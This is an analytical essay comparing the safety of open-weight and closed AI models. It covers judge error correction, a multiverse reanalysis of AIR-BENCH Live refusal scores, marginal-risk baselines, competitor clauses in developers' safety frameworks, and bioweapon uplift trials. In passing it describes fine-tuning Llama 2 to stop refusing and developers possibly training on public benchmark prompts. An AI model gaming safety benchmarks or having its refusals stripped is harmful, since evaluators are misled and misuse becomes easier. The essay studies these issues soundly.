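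The same thing happened in Fiedler's biology test. One judge wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting the scores with one set of error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points. A correction based on human-labelled answers from each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's Se and Sp for each model and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or its accuracy differs between models.

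The human labels also add uncertainty. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe labelled answers from each group, the corrected gap in the worked example would be uncertain by about nine points either way, even without other sources of error. Reducing that to two points would take more than 2,000 labelled answers of each kind per group. A few hundred labels are therefore enough to test whether a 40-point gap is real, but too few to test a three-point gap.

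## What happens when one published table is analysed in many ways?

The choices described so far interact, as a small table of real scores shows. AIR-BENCH Live, a safety benchmark from July 2026, tested 14 models, seven of them clearly closed and six clearly open-weight. Its developers were not trying to compare the two groups, so they had no obvious reason to pick models that favoured either.

The benchmark updates *AIR-BENCH 2024*, which Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built from the risks named in government regulations and company policies. In the update, software looks for new laws, adds categories and rewrites the prompts with little human help. The new version covers 335 kinds of risk, including theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks, with 670 prompts in English and 2,680 across four languages. GPT-5.4-mini scores each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive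 answer and 0 for full compliance. A model's score is the average across its answers, so higher means safer. The team also ran the 2024 prompts on the same models with the same judge.

| Model | Weights | Released | New prompts, English | New prompts, four languages | 2024 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | Apr 2026 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | May 2026 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
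| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | Oct 2025 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Grok 4.3 | closed | 2026 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | Apr 2025 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 2025 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | Dec 2024 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 2025 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | open | Jul 2025 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | open | Apr 2024 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
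| GPT-4o | closed | May 2024 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | Dec 2025 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek R1 | open | Jan 2025 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large | unclear | unclear | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The dates of the newest models matter most. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* is dated 23 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* gives 28 May. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* lists the model from 27 May. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* dates that model to 15 October 2025.

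GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because filters on OpenAI's and Anthropic's services blocked every prompt before it reached the models. Nobody knows how the models themselves would have answered, so the scores aren't evidence of perfect refusal training.

### Which Mistral Large?

Mistral has used the name "Mistral Large" for five models, and the table doesn't specify a version. The version matters because Mistral Large has by far the lowest score.

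The original Mistral Large, from February 2024, had closed weights, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large*. Mistral retired it from its own service on 16 June 2025 (Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 1.0*), a year before AIR-BENCH Live appeared. But anyone can download the later versions. Mistral released the July 2024 model with open weights under a research licence and retired it in March 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0*. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* lists the next version as open-weight too. Mistral released the weights of Large 3 under the permissive Apache licence in December 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The fifth model came out in October 2026 (Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*), too late for the test.

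A researcher who relied on a marketplace listing could easily get this wrong. OpenRouter's listing for *Mistral Large* describes the July 2024 version but gives the February 2024 version's release date. It also gives a knowledge cutoff of November 2024, which is later than both releases. Even so, the version in the table was almost certainly open-weight. The only other possibility is that the team found the original version on another company's servers. Mistral had released both versions by the end of 2025.

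### Twelve gaps from one table

Suppose a researcher doesn't check any of this and treats the status of Mistral Large as unsettled. She could count it as open-weight, count it as closed, or drop it. She could use all the models or only those released by the end of 2025. She could also keep or drop Anthropic's two models, to see whether one company with high scores produces the result. These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications.

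When all 14 models are included and Mistral Large counts as open-weight, the closed models average 0.781 on the English prompts and the open-weight ones 0.526, a gap of 25.6 points (a point is a hundredth of the scale). The table below gives the gap for every specification and for three further changes: using medians instead of means, all four languages instead of English, and the 2024 prompts instead of the new ones.

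| Mistral Large | Models | Anthropic | Gap between means | Between medians | Means, four languages | Means, 2024 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | all | kept | 25.6 | 11.0 | 25.6 | 16.3 |
| dropped | all | kept | 20.1 | 10.5 | 20.0 | 10.7 |
| open | all | left out | 18.6 | 4.0 | 18.1 | 10.1 |
| open | to 2025 | kept | 16.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| dropped | all | left out | 13.2 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 4.6 |
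| closed | all | kept | 12.9 | 7.0 | 12.7 | 4.5 |
| dropped | to 2025 | kept | 10.8 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| open | to 2025 | left out | 8.8 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| closed | all | left out | 4.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | −2.7 |
| dropped | to 2025 | left out | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −4.5 |
| closed | to 2025 | kept | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.6 | −6.2 |
| closed | to 2025 | left out | −7.0 | −2.0 | −9.1 | −13.1 |

The 12 gaps in the main column range from −7.0 to 25.6 points, and 11 of them favour the closed group. Moving Mistral Large from open to closed has the largest effect, lowering the gap by 14.4 points on average. Mistral Large scores 25 points below the next-lowest model, so including it lowers the score of either group.

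The date limit lowers the gap by an average of 10.3 points. It removes three closed models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3) but no open-weight models, because the table has none from 2026. Several open-weight models from that year were available by July, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The full table therefore compares some of the newest closed models with open-weight models that are at least seven months old. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the gap by an average of 7.5 points, since the company has two of the three highest scores.

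Using medians cuts the largest gap by more than half, because medians give no extra weight to the two perfect scores or to Mistral's very low one. Using all four languages changes the results much less. The largest gap stays the same, because both groups' averages fall by 2.3 points.

Returning to the 2024 prompts changes the results far more. Four of the 12 gaps become negative, and the median gap falls from 11.8 points to 3.2. The new prompts lowered the average of the open-weight group, including Mistral Large, by 10.7 points, but that of the closed group by only 1.4. With the filters blocking everything, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 couldn't score lower, but the other five closed models lost only 2.0 points on average. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 20 points and Kimi K2 lost 19, which moved Kimi K2 from fourth place to ninth. The old prompts had been public for two years, so some developers may have trained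 their models on them or on similar ones. The new prompts may also be harder in a way that affects some models more than others. These scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Which specifications are defensible?

The only negative gap in the main column requires counting Mistral Large as closed, which is almost certainly a factual error. Analysts can reasonably disagree about whether to use a mean or a median, but whether a model's weights can be downloaded is a matter of fact. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), which applies the method to research on scientific teams, repeats Del Giudice and Gangestad's warning that adding clearly inferior measures to good ones inflates the apparent uncertainty, and a wrong label has the same effect. Without the four specifications that use this label, the remaining eight gaps are all positive, ranging from 3.3 to 25.6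 points.

Dropping Mistral Large is harder to judge. The bibliometric study ran every model both with and without outliers, but in its standard regressions this meant removing only 17 of 108,322 records. Here it means removing one of seven open-weight models, and removing it because of its low score would be selecting data by their result. A better reason to drop it is that nobody knows which version the team tested. But the version of GPT-4o is also missing from the table, and versions can differ noticeably. A rerun of the 2024 benchmark for the UK AI Security Institute's *AIR Bench* used a later GPT-4o than the original test and found a difference of about 10% in refusal rates. If the researcher drops both Mistral Large and GPT-4o, the gap is 23.8 points instead of 20.1.

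Leaving out Anthropic is a reasonable check on whether the result depends on one company, but not a good estimate of how closed models behave. Checking only the closed developer with the best scores also tilts the multiverse towards smaller gaps. The researcher should leave out each of the nine developers in turn:

| Developer left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18.6 |
| Mistral | 20.1 |
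| DeepSeek | 23.3 |
| OpenAI | 25.6 |
| xAI | 26.6 |
| Moonshot | 27.1 |
| Alibaba | 28.0 |
| Meta | 29.5 |
| Google | 31.2 |

So no single developer accounts for the gap, and leaving out Anthropic reduces it most.

Whether to limit the release dates depends on why the open-weight models are older. If the team happened to choose older ones, the age difference is a flaw in the sample and the researcher should remove it. If a company earns less money when it publishes weights, and so updates its safety training more slowly, the delay is one of the ways openness affects safety, and adjusting for it would hide part of the effect. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends running a multiverse only within causal assumptions that somebody is prepared to defend, and reporting how much of the disagreement comes from those assumptions. It reanalysed three well-known multiverses this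 way. One result remained fragile, another had been unstable because of specifications that no stated assumption justified, and the third was no longer judged fragile.

The 12 specifications also leave out an important choice, whether to include models that never received the prompts. Someone choosing a commercial service should include these models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, while someone studying refusal training should exclude them. Excluding them and counting Mistral Large as open-weight gives a gap of 16.8 points. The date limit gives almost the same gap, 16.2 points, because it removes the same two models plus Grok 4.3. The table can't show how much of the newest closed models' lead comes from better training and how much from filters.

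It does allow a rough bound. If both blocked models would have scored x without filters, the closed group's average would be

(3.47 + 2x) ÷ 7

where 3.47 is the sum of the other five closed scores. This equals the open-weight average of 0.526 when x is 0.105, which is about half the score of Mistral Large. Unless both models are that compliant without their filters, the closed group in this sample stays ahead.

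### Shuffling nine developers

The models come from only nine developers. The table lists closed models from four of them and open-weight models from the other five, counting Mistral. There are 126 ways to choose which four are labelled "closed".

Three of the 126 labellings give a gap of at least 25.6 points. They are the real labelling and two that keep OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the closed group but replace Google with Alibaba (27.4 points) or Moonshot (25.9). The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/126, or 2.4%. If every developer counts equally, however many models it has in the table, only two labellings reach the real gap and p is 2/126, or 1.6%.

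A one-sided test is fair only if the researcher committed to the direction beforehand. If she would also have reported a large gap in favour of open-weight models, she has to count the four labellings that give one, which raises p to 7/126, or 5.6%, just above the usual threshold. (With developers weighted equally, it is 5/126, or 4.0%.) If the two blocked models are excluded, ten labellings match or exceed the real gap of 16.8 points, so even the one-sided p rises to 7.9%.

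These calculations treat developers as interchangeable apart from the open or closed label. That assumption is doubtful because three of the four closed developers have a model from 2026 or an unusually strong filter, and none of the open-weight developers does. Shuffling the labels can't correct for this difference. The result is suggestive evidence that these closed services score safer than these older open-weight models.

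The precision of the gap depends mainly on the number of developers, so a larger set of prompts would barely help. With 670 prompts, chance moves a single model's score by less than four points either way, whereas the averages of developers within the same group have a standard deviation of about 17 points.

The scores also cover many kinds of harm. Many models score below 0.10 on advice in heavily regulated fields and on automated decisions, while nearly all score above 0.75 on non-consensual nudity. A company can do better on this benchmark by training its model to avoid legal or medical questions, without making the model any less useful to a terrorist. The team didn't measure how often the filters block harmless requests. It acknowledges that relying on a single judge may have introduced bias, and that judge comes from OpenAI, which has two models in the table. The team also didn't modify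 any of the open-weight models, so the scores are evidence only about the compliance claim.

### A design for a full-scale study

No published study seems to have run a multiverse analysis of the safety gap between open-weight and closed models. The nearest precedent is the scaffolding study, in which Gringras reported a separate significance test for each specification without correcting for the number of tests. A study designed to compare open and closed models could avoid most of the problems in the AIR-BENCH Live table, provided its researchers register their plan before collecting any answers.

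The researchers would mainly measure the difference in harmful compliance between closed models as their companies serve them and open-weight models run from the downloaded files without filters. This difference describes what people get from each kind of release before anyone modifies the weights, but it combines the effects of training and filters. The researchers should therefore also test the same open-weight models on the same requests behind a published filter such as Llama Guard. They would draw a separate curve for each comparison and never pool the two. The change between the curves would show how much of the gap an ordinary host could close by adding a filter.

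The researchers would select the newest flagship and the newest small model from every developer that had released one in the previous 12 months, rather than invite companies to nominate their best performers. The 12-month limit would keep age differences small without requiring exact matches. Separating flagships from small models would avoid comparing a closed flagship with an open-weight model that fits on a laptop. The researchers would record each model's exact version, test date and host, and would download the weights themselves before calling a model open.

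**Choices.** Four choices would be enough for each curve:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Requests | two published benchmarks; one newly written set |
| Judge | three language models from different companies |
| Partial answers | count as half; count as harmful |
| Averaging | every developer equally; every model equally |

That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 specifications per curve. The newly written requests matter because the AIR-BENCH results changed so much between old and new prompts. If the gap appears only on the new set, the researchers should investigate whether developers trained on the published requests. An adjustment for ability would go on another curve, since it depends on an assumption about whether ability causes the gap or is part of what openness changes.

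**Exclusions.** The researchers would not exclude any model because of its score. They would count requests blocked by a filter as refusals and resend requests that failed for technical reasons. If more than 5% of a model's answers were still missing or unreadable, they would drop the model from every specification but publish its partial results. They would also leave out each developer in turn, not just those with extreme scores.

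Most models capable of judging the answers come from companies whose models would be in the study, so a substitute would take over whenever a judge would otherwise score its own company's models. People would label a few hundred answers from open-weight models and a few hundred from closed models, without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers would use these labels to calculate each judge's error rates for the two groups, and would correct for any differences before drawing the curve. The models being studied would also answer an equal number of harmless requests, and the researchers would report over-refusal next to the main result.

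The planned test would use the median of the 36 gaps as its statistic and get a single two-sided p-value by shuffling labels among developers. For companies that make both kinds of model, such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the shuffle would swap labels only within the company. Each such company doubles the number of possible labellings, so adding three of them to five closed-only and five open-only developers raises the number from 252 to 2,016. To make claims about individual specifications as well, the researchers would need to correct for testing many at once. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes existing work that provides this correction, with tests for both the whole multiverse and single specifications.

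The number of developers limits what even this study could detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the 5% level, the number needed in each group is roughly

16 × (standard deviation between developers ÷ gap)²

With a spread of 17 points between developers, as in AIR-BENCH Live, detecting a gap of 26 points would take about seven developers per group, and a gap of 20 points about 12. A gap of 10 points would take about 46 per group, far more than the number of companies making leading closed models. Comparing open and closed models from the same company helps because it removes most of the differences between companies, but there are only three such pairs, and each company chooses which of its models to release openly. The study could therefore confirm or rule out a large gap, but probably not a small one.

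The researchers should publish every answer along with the scores. Anyone who preferred a different judge or definition of harm could then add specifications without paying to run the models again. Readers could also look for mistakes in the scoring software, like the one in the scaffolding study.

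## What is marginal risk, and measured against what?

Benchmark scores alone cannot test the claim that open release adds harm. That claim is about marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under the baseline

The baseline is the situation without the release. If fraudsters could already do just as well with other tools, even a model that writes every fraudulent email they ask for has a marginal risk of zero. Marginal risk can also be negative, because defenders use new models too. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness, but there is much less agreement about the baseline.

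Marginal risk should be expressed as an absolute amount, such as extra deaths or extra successful attacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the same percentage increase means far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks.

### Six steps from a threat to an estimate

The usual framework comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Foundation models are large general-purpose models. Phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money, illustrates the framework's six steps.

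The analyst first identifies the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. Second, she estimates the existing risk, which for phishing is how much happens without open-weight models. Third, she describes the existing defences, such as spam filters. Fourth, she looks for evidence of marginal risk. A model may write more convincing phishing emails, but these do little extra harm if the filters catch them as reliably as emails written by people. Fifth, she asks how easily people could defend themselves against any new risk, perhaps using the same models. Last, she states her assumptions and uncertainties.

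Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse and got opposite results:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | hackers, from individuals to states | individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | attackers have long had automated tools | people already used Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| Existing defences | layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | platforms take down known images |
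| Evidence of marginal risk | no known successful use of an open model | vast numbers of images, made with little skill |
| Ease of defence | defenders can run the same tools first | some models run on a phone, so containing them is not feasible |
| Main assumption | defenders keep better access to the best tools | people will go on misusing models already released |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | low | considerable |

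"Open-weight models are dangerous" was therefore a poor summary even in 2024, because the answer depended on the harm. The result for software flaws is also out of date. The example given was Llama 2, which, like ChatGPT, could spot a known flaw in a short piece of code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws. The low rating might still be right, but somebody would have to repeat the six steps to find out.

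### Seven studies and 42 grades

Kapoor and colleagues also checked how well earlier research had covered the steps. They chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and graded its treatment of each step as complete, partial or absent.

| Kind of misuse | Steps covered fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Voice-cloning scams | 2 | 4 | 0 |
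| Disinformation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fake intimate images | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Phishing | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cyberattacks | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Of the 42 grades, 13 (31%) are for full coverage, 15 for partial coverage and 14 for none. Six of the seven studies clearly identified the threat they examined, but only one gave full evidence of marginal risk, and four gave none.

The only complete study was on child sexual abuse material. It measured a baseline by examining online forums, where less than 1% of the material was photorealistic and computer-generated. It found that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, and that users had disabled its watermarks. The study also described the harm that more of this material would do, such as overwhelming the investigators who look for real victims.

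Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. On its own, such a study doesn't show whether open models increase the risk, and readers who want to dismiss the danger sometimes forget that it doesn't rule out an increase.

The survey is small, and the researchers chose and graded the studies themselves. Several worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But the researchers give a reason for every grade, so a sceptic can check them. The gap in the evidence remains. Casper and colleagues still call the added risk of open-weight models unclear. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically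 with a baseline. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

### Three baselines, three answers

Suppose that 10% of the people who attempt some harmful project succeed with web search alone. With closed models and their safeguards, 14% succeed, and with the best open-weight models already available, 28% do. A developer now publishes a better open-weight model, and the figure rises to 30%. (All these numbers are invented.)

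| Baseline | Success under the baseline (%) | Success with the release (%) | Marginal risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Closed models with safeguards | 14 | 30 | 16 |
| Existing open-weight models | 28 | 30 | 2 |

A critic could truthfully report 20 points and the developer 2, because they are estimating different things. Averaging their figures would make no more sense than averaging the results for released and modified models.

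The web-search baseline shows how much AI has changed the danger since people had only older tools, which a health ministry needs to know when planning defences. The baseline of existing open-weight models shows what this one release changes. The closed baseline is the least straightforward. For a developer choosing between publishing a model and keeping it behind a service, the right comparison is with the same model behind that service, not with other closed models on sale. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the service would be safe. OpenAI's biology comparison of gpt-oss with o3 did not test whether it would be, because it used a version of o3 without refusals.

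A debatable baseline is better than none. Stanford HAI, which published a summary of the framework, calls an MIT study of chatbots and biological weapons a "cautionary tale" because it didn't compare chatbots with web search. Two later studies made that comparison and found no significant advantage over web search.

Even "existing models" is ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* asks whether the baseline includes a company's own earlier systems or only its competitors'. If a company's own systems count, it could release a risky model and then cite that model as proof that the next one adds little risk. The paper also asks whether to count systems that competitors are expected to release. If every company counts them, each can act recklessly because it expects the others to do the same.

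### Ten small steps

The 28% in the example didn't appear overnight. Suppose it built up through nine releases, each adding 2 points to the success rate of the one before, and the new model is the tenth. The rate then goes from 10% to 12%, 14% and so on up to 30%. A rule that approves any release adding less than 3 points would approve all ten. Yet if R₀ is the rate with web search alone and R₁₀ the rate after the tenth release,

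total increase = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀ = 20 points

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so earlier increases drop out of every later calculation. With a fixed baseline they still count, so a ceiling of 15 points above web search, for example, would rule out the eighth release, which would bring the total to 16. A developer can also easily exploit the moving baseline by splitting one 4-point step into two releases that each pass.

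*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) names the two approaches. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper found that developers' safety policies did not consistently say which one they used, and warned that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look safe while total risk became unacceptable. It recommends that developers name their baseline, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce total risk before it gets too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about successive open releases.

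This objection is correct about the total, but it doesn't show that the tenth release should be stopped. Stopping it would prevent only 2 of the 20 percentage points, and the tenth developer would be restricted because of what the other nine did. The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A government that sets a rule before the first release chooses between 10% and 30%, while a company that can't influence anyone else chooses between 28% and 30%. Governments can limit the whole series, so it is a mistake for them to use the company's calculation.

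### Companies that compare themselves with competitors

Several leading companies have written a post-AI baseline into their safety frameworks, the documents that say which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, found such frameworks at 13 organisations in October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models:

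| Company and date of framework | Clause |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system of "High or Critical capability" without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | may adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
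| Meta, February 2025 | counts a model as critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | considers what a model adds to available tools, including "currently available open-weights models" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | considers what a model adds to public research and "existing tools", which might include other models |

Anthropic and OpenAI attached conditions. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate it. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

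Anthropic's clause has grown. Its 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The company substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. The new policy also requires regular risk reports, which Mowshowitz says are meant to cover absolute risk even where the marginal risk is small. That partly answers the objection about accumulation, because readers can see the total risk. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

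These clauses mostly govern closed services, but open-weight models can set the baseline the clauses use. A downloadable model whose refusals anyone can remove stays in that baseline permanently, whereas a closed competitor that weakens its filters can later restore them. A single open release could therefore lower the standard that several closed companies have to meet. None of the benchmark scores in this debate would measure that effect.

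### "Everyone else does it"

Williams and colleagues examine the claim that a company adds no risk when it lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. For deliberate misuse, this would require criminals to know about the competitor's less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

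Open-weight models make the second condition especially doubtful. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, though hosted copies make switching easier. If a closed company dropped its biology filters because K3 was downloadable, it would offer help to people who had never managed to use K3, or never heard of it. But an open-weight competitor is easier to assess, because a company can download the model and test it, whereas a closed competitor may keep some of its safeguards secret.

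The excuse fails completely for accidents, because each company's harms add to the total. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, a second company that adopts the same poor standard for another 50 million users harms about 50 more people. The risk of losing control of a model adds up in a similar way. Williams and colleagues note that having two models with a 1% chance each, rather than one, could double the probability of such an event.

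A harder case arises when a single company's caution really would make no difference. Williams and colleagues borrow an example from liability law. A man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that protecting him would not have saved him, because the other four mines would still have made him ill. Each mine's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though their combined exposure killed him. Some courts would hold all five operators liable anyway. Meta's wording has the same problem, since two equally dangerous models could each escape the "critical" label because the other exists.

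The example shows that marginal risk is a bad measure of responsibility. It is still a good guide to what one company can achieve alone, which is very little if the others do nothing. Google DeepMind similarly argues in its framework that some measures reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The limited effect of acting alone is a reason to adopt common rules rather than give up on safeguards.

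Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones, but they use a different baseline. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Under the AI companies' clauses, the baseline can be the least careful competitor. Williams and colleagues suggest that no aviation regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

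### Banning what people already have

The best defence of the post-AI baseline is that banning a new model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already on thousands of hard disks, and the ban deprives hospitals, researchers and small companies of the new model's benefits. Tse and colleagues treat the added risk as minimal when a model only offers abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Z.AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is valid.

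A new model adds no marginal risk over an older one only if the older model is as good at the harmful task once its safeguards are removed, and the same people can run it. A new model that is no more capable would still fail the second condition if it fit on a laptop or were much cheaper to use at scale. A developer who claims "no marginal risk" because the two models have similar benchmark scores hasn't shown that either condition holds.

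The usual argument against open release is that it can't be reversed, but this also means that once a model's weights are public, banning an equivalent model doesn't reduce the danger, because nobody can recall the existing copies. Irreversibility still matters when a developer underestimates the marginal risk, because the developer can't correct the mistake after release. Suppose the estimate is 2 points and the true figure is 8. A closed developer that notices after three months can tighten its safeguards and end the extra risk then. With open weights, the extra risk lasts until somebody else would have published an equivalent model anyway. That is twice as long as in the closed case if the equivalent would have come six months after release, and 20 times as long if it would have come after five years.

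Irreversibility matters most when a model is far ahead of anything else people can download, and hardly at all when it is behind. Tse and colleagues propose something similar, with the strictest checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models and light checks for those well below them. But the best closed models are the wrong baseline for judging irreversibility, because a model well below them can still be the most capable one available without enforceable safeguards. Releasing it gives people whatever capability it has beyond other downloadable models.

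A developer can reduce the chance of a permanent mistake by releasing a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through its own service, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. The earlier stages give the developer evidence while it can still withhold the weights, though a few weeks of monitored use will not show what people do with a modified copy.

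The lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far also doesn't settle how large the risk is. Özcan and colleagues write that it "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That is slightly too strong, since each year without a catastrophe is some evidence of safety, but the evidence is weak when disasters are rare. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of going three years without one. The record also comes from past models, and the baseline has changed since then.

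Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known kinds of misuse and offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk. Two people who agree on the baseline and on the 2 points can therefore still disagree about whether to publish, if one values what the hospitals would gain more than the other does.

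## Do experiments on biological misuse show added risk from open release?

Many arguments about open release turn on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers study this with uplift trials. They assign people at random to two groups, one that may use a language model as well as the internet and a control group that may use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders who don't know which participants had the model score the results. Because the assignment is random, talent and motivation differ between the groups only by chance, so a large enough difference in results must come from the model. It can be expressed in two ways:

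uplift in points = success rate with the model − success rate without it

risk ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

Participants answer questions, write plans or practise related skills on harmless materials, so every trial measures uplift on a substitute for the dangerous task.

### The first studies and their control groups

The earliest study, a 2023 classroom exercise by Emily Soice and colleagues, had no control group. Students without scientific training questioned chatbots, which supplied relevant information about dangerous biology, but nobody checked whether other students could have found it with a search engine.

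Later that year Anjali Gopal and colleagues had people at a hackathon put malicious questions to two copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model. One copy was as released, and the researchers had fine-tuned the other to stop refusing. The modified copy gave far more information. Because the study compared it with a model that refused, rather than with what people could find on the internet, the result supports the claim that users can remove safeguards but doesn't show that removing them adds harm.

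Two studies from 2024 had control groups that used the internet without a language model. In one, the research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to write a plan for a biological attack with or without a language model from 2023. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). With 15 teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

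OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 had 100 participants, half biology experts and half students. The model raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI concluded that the uplift was mild at most, since no result was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Without the Bonferroni correction, researchers who make ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten has to reach 0.5%. This reduces the risk of false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. A comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level has only about a 50% chance at the 0.5% level.

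The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was too strict and had hidden a worrying result. OpenAI itself had noted that total accuracy would have counted as significant if it had been the only outcome. Marcus had a point, because a strict correction reduces false positives by making real effects easier to miss, and safety testers have more reason to worry about missing one. But choosing total accuracy after seeing the results would also be a mistake. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming one main outcome in advance.

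OpenAI also counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10, a level it considered worrying. Such a cut-off ignores an improvement from 5 to 7 but counts one from 7.9 to 8. With about 25 experts in each group, few would cross the line in either, which makes a difference hard to detect. (Gupta and colleagues also write that OpenAI had no control group and no randomisation. That is wrong, and their own table lists the study as a randomised trial.)

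*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) reports a trial that Meta ran on its own open-weight model. Meta gave teams of two people six hours to write a plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3 and judged the risk from releasing the weights to be low.

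Other developers have treated inconclusive results differently. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. "We found no significant uplift" and "we could not rule out uplift" can describe the same data. A developer chooses which to act on based on who it thinks should bear the burden of proof. A developer that can't withdraw its model has more reason to act on the second.

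### 153 novices in a real laboratory

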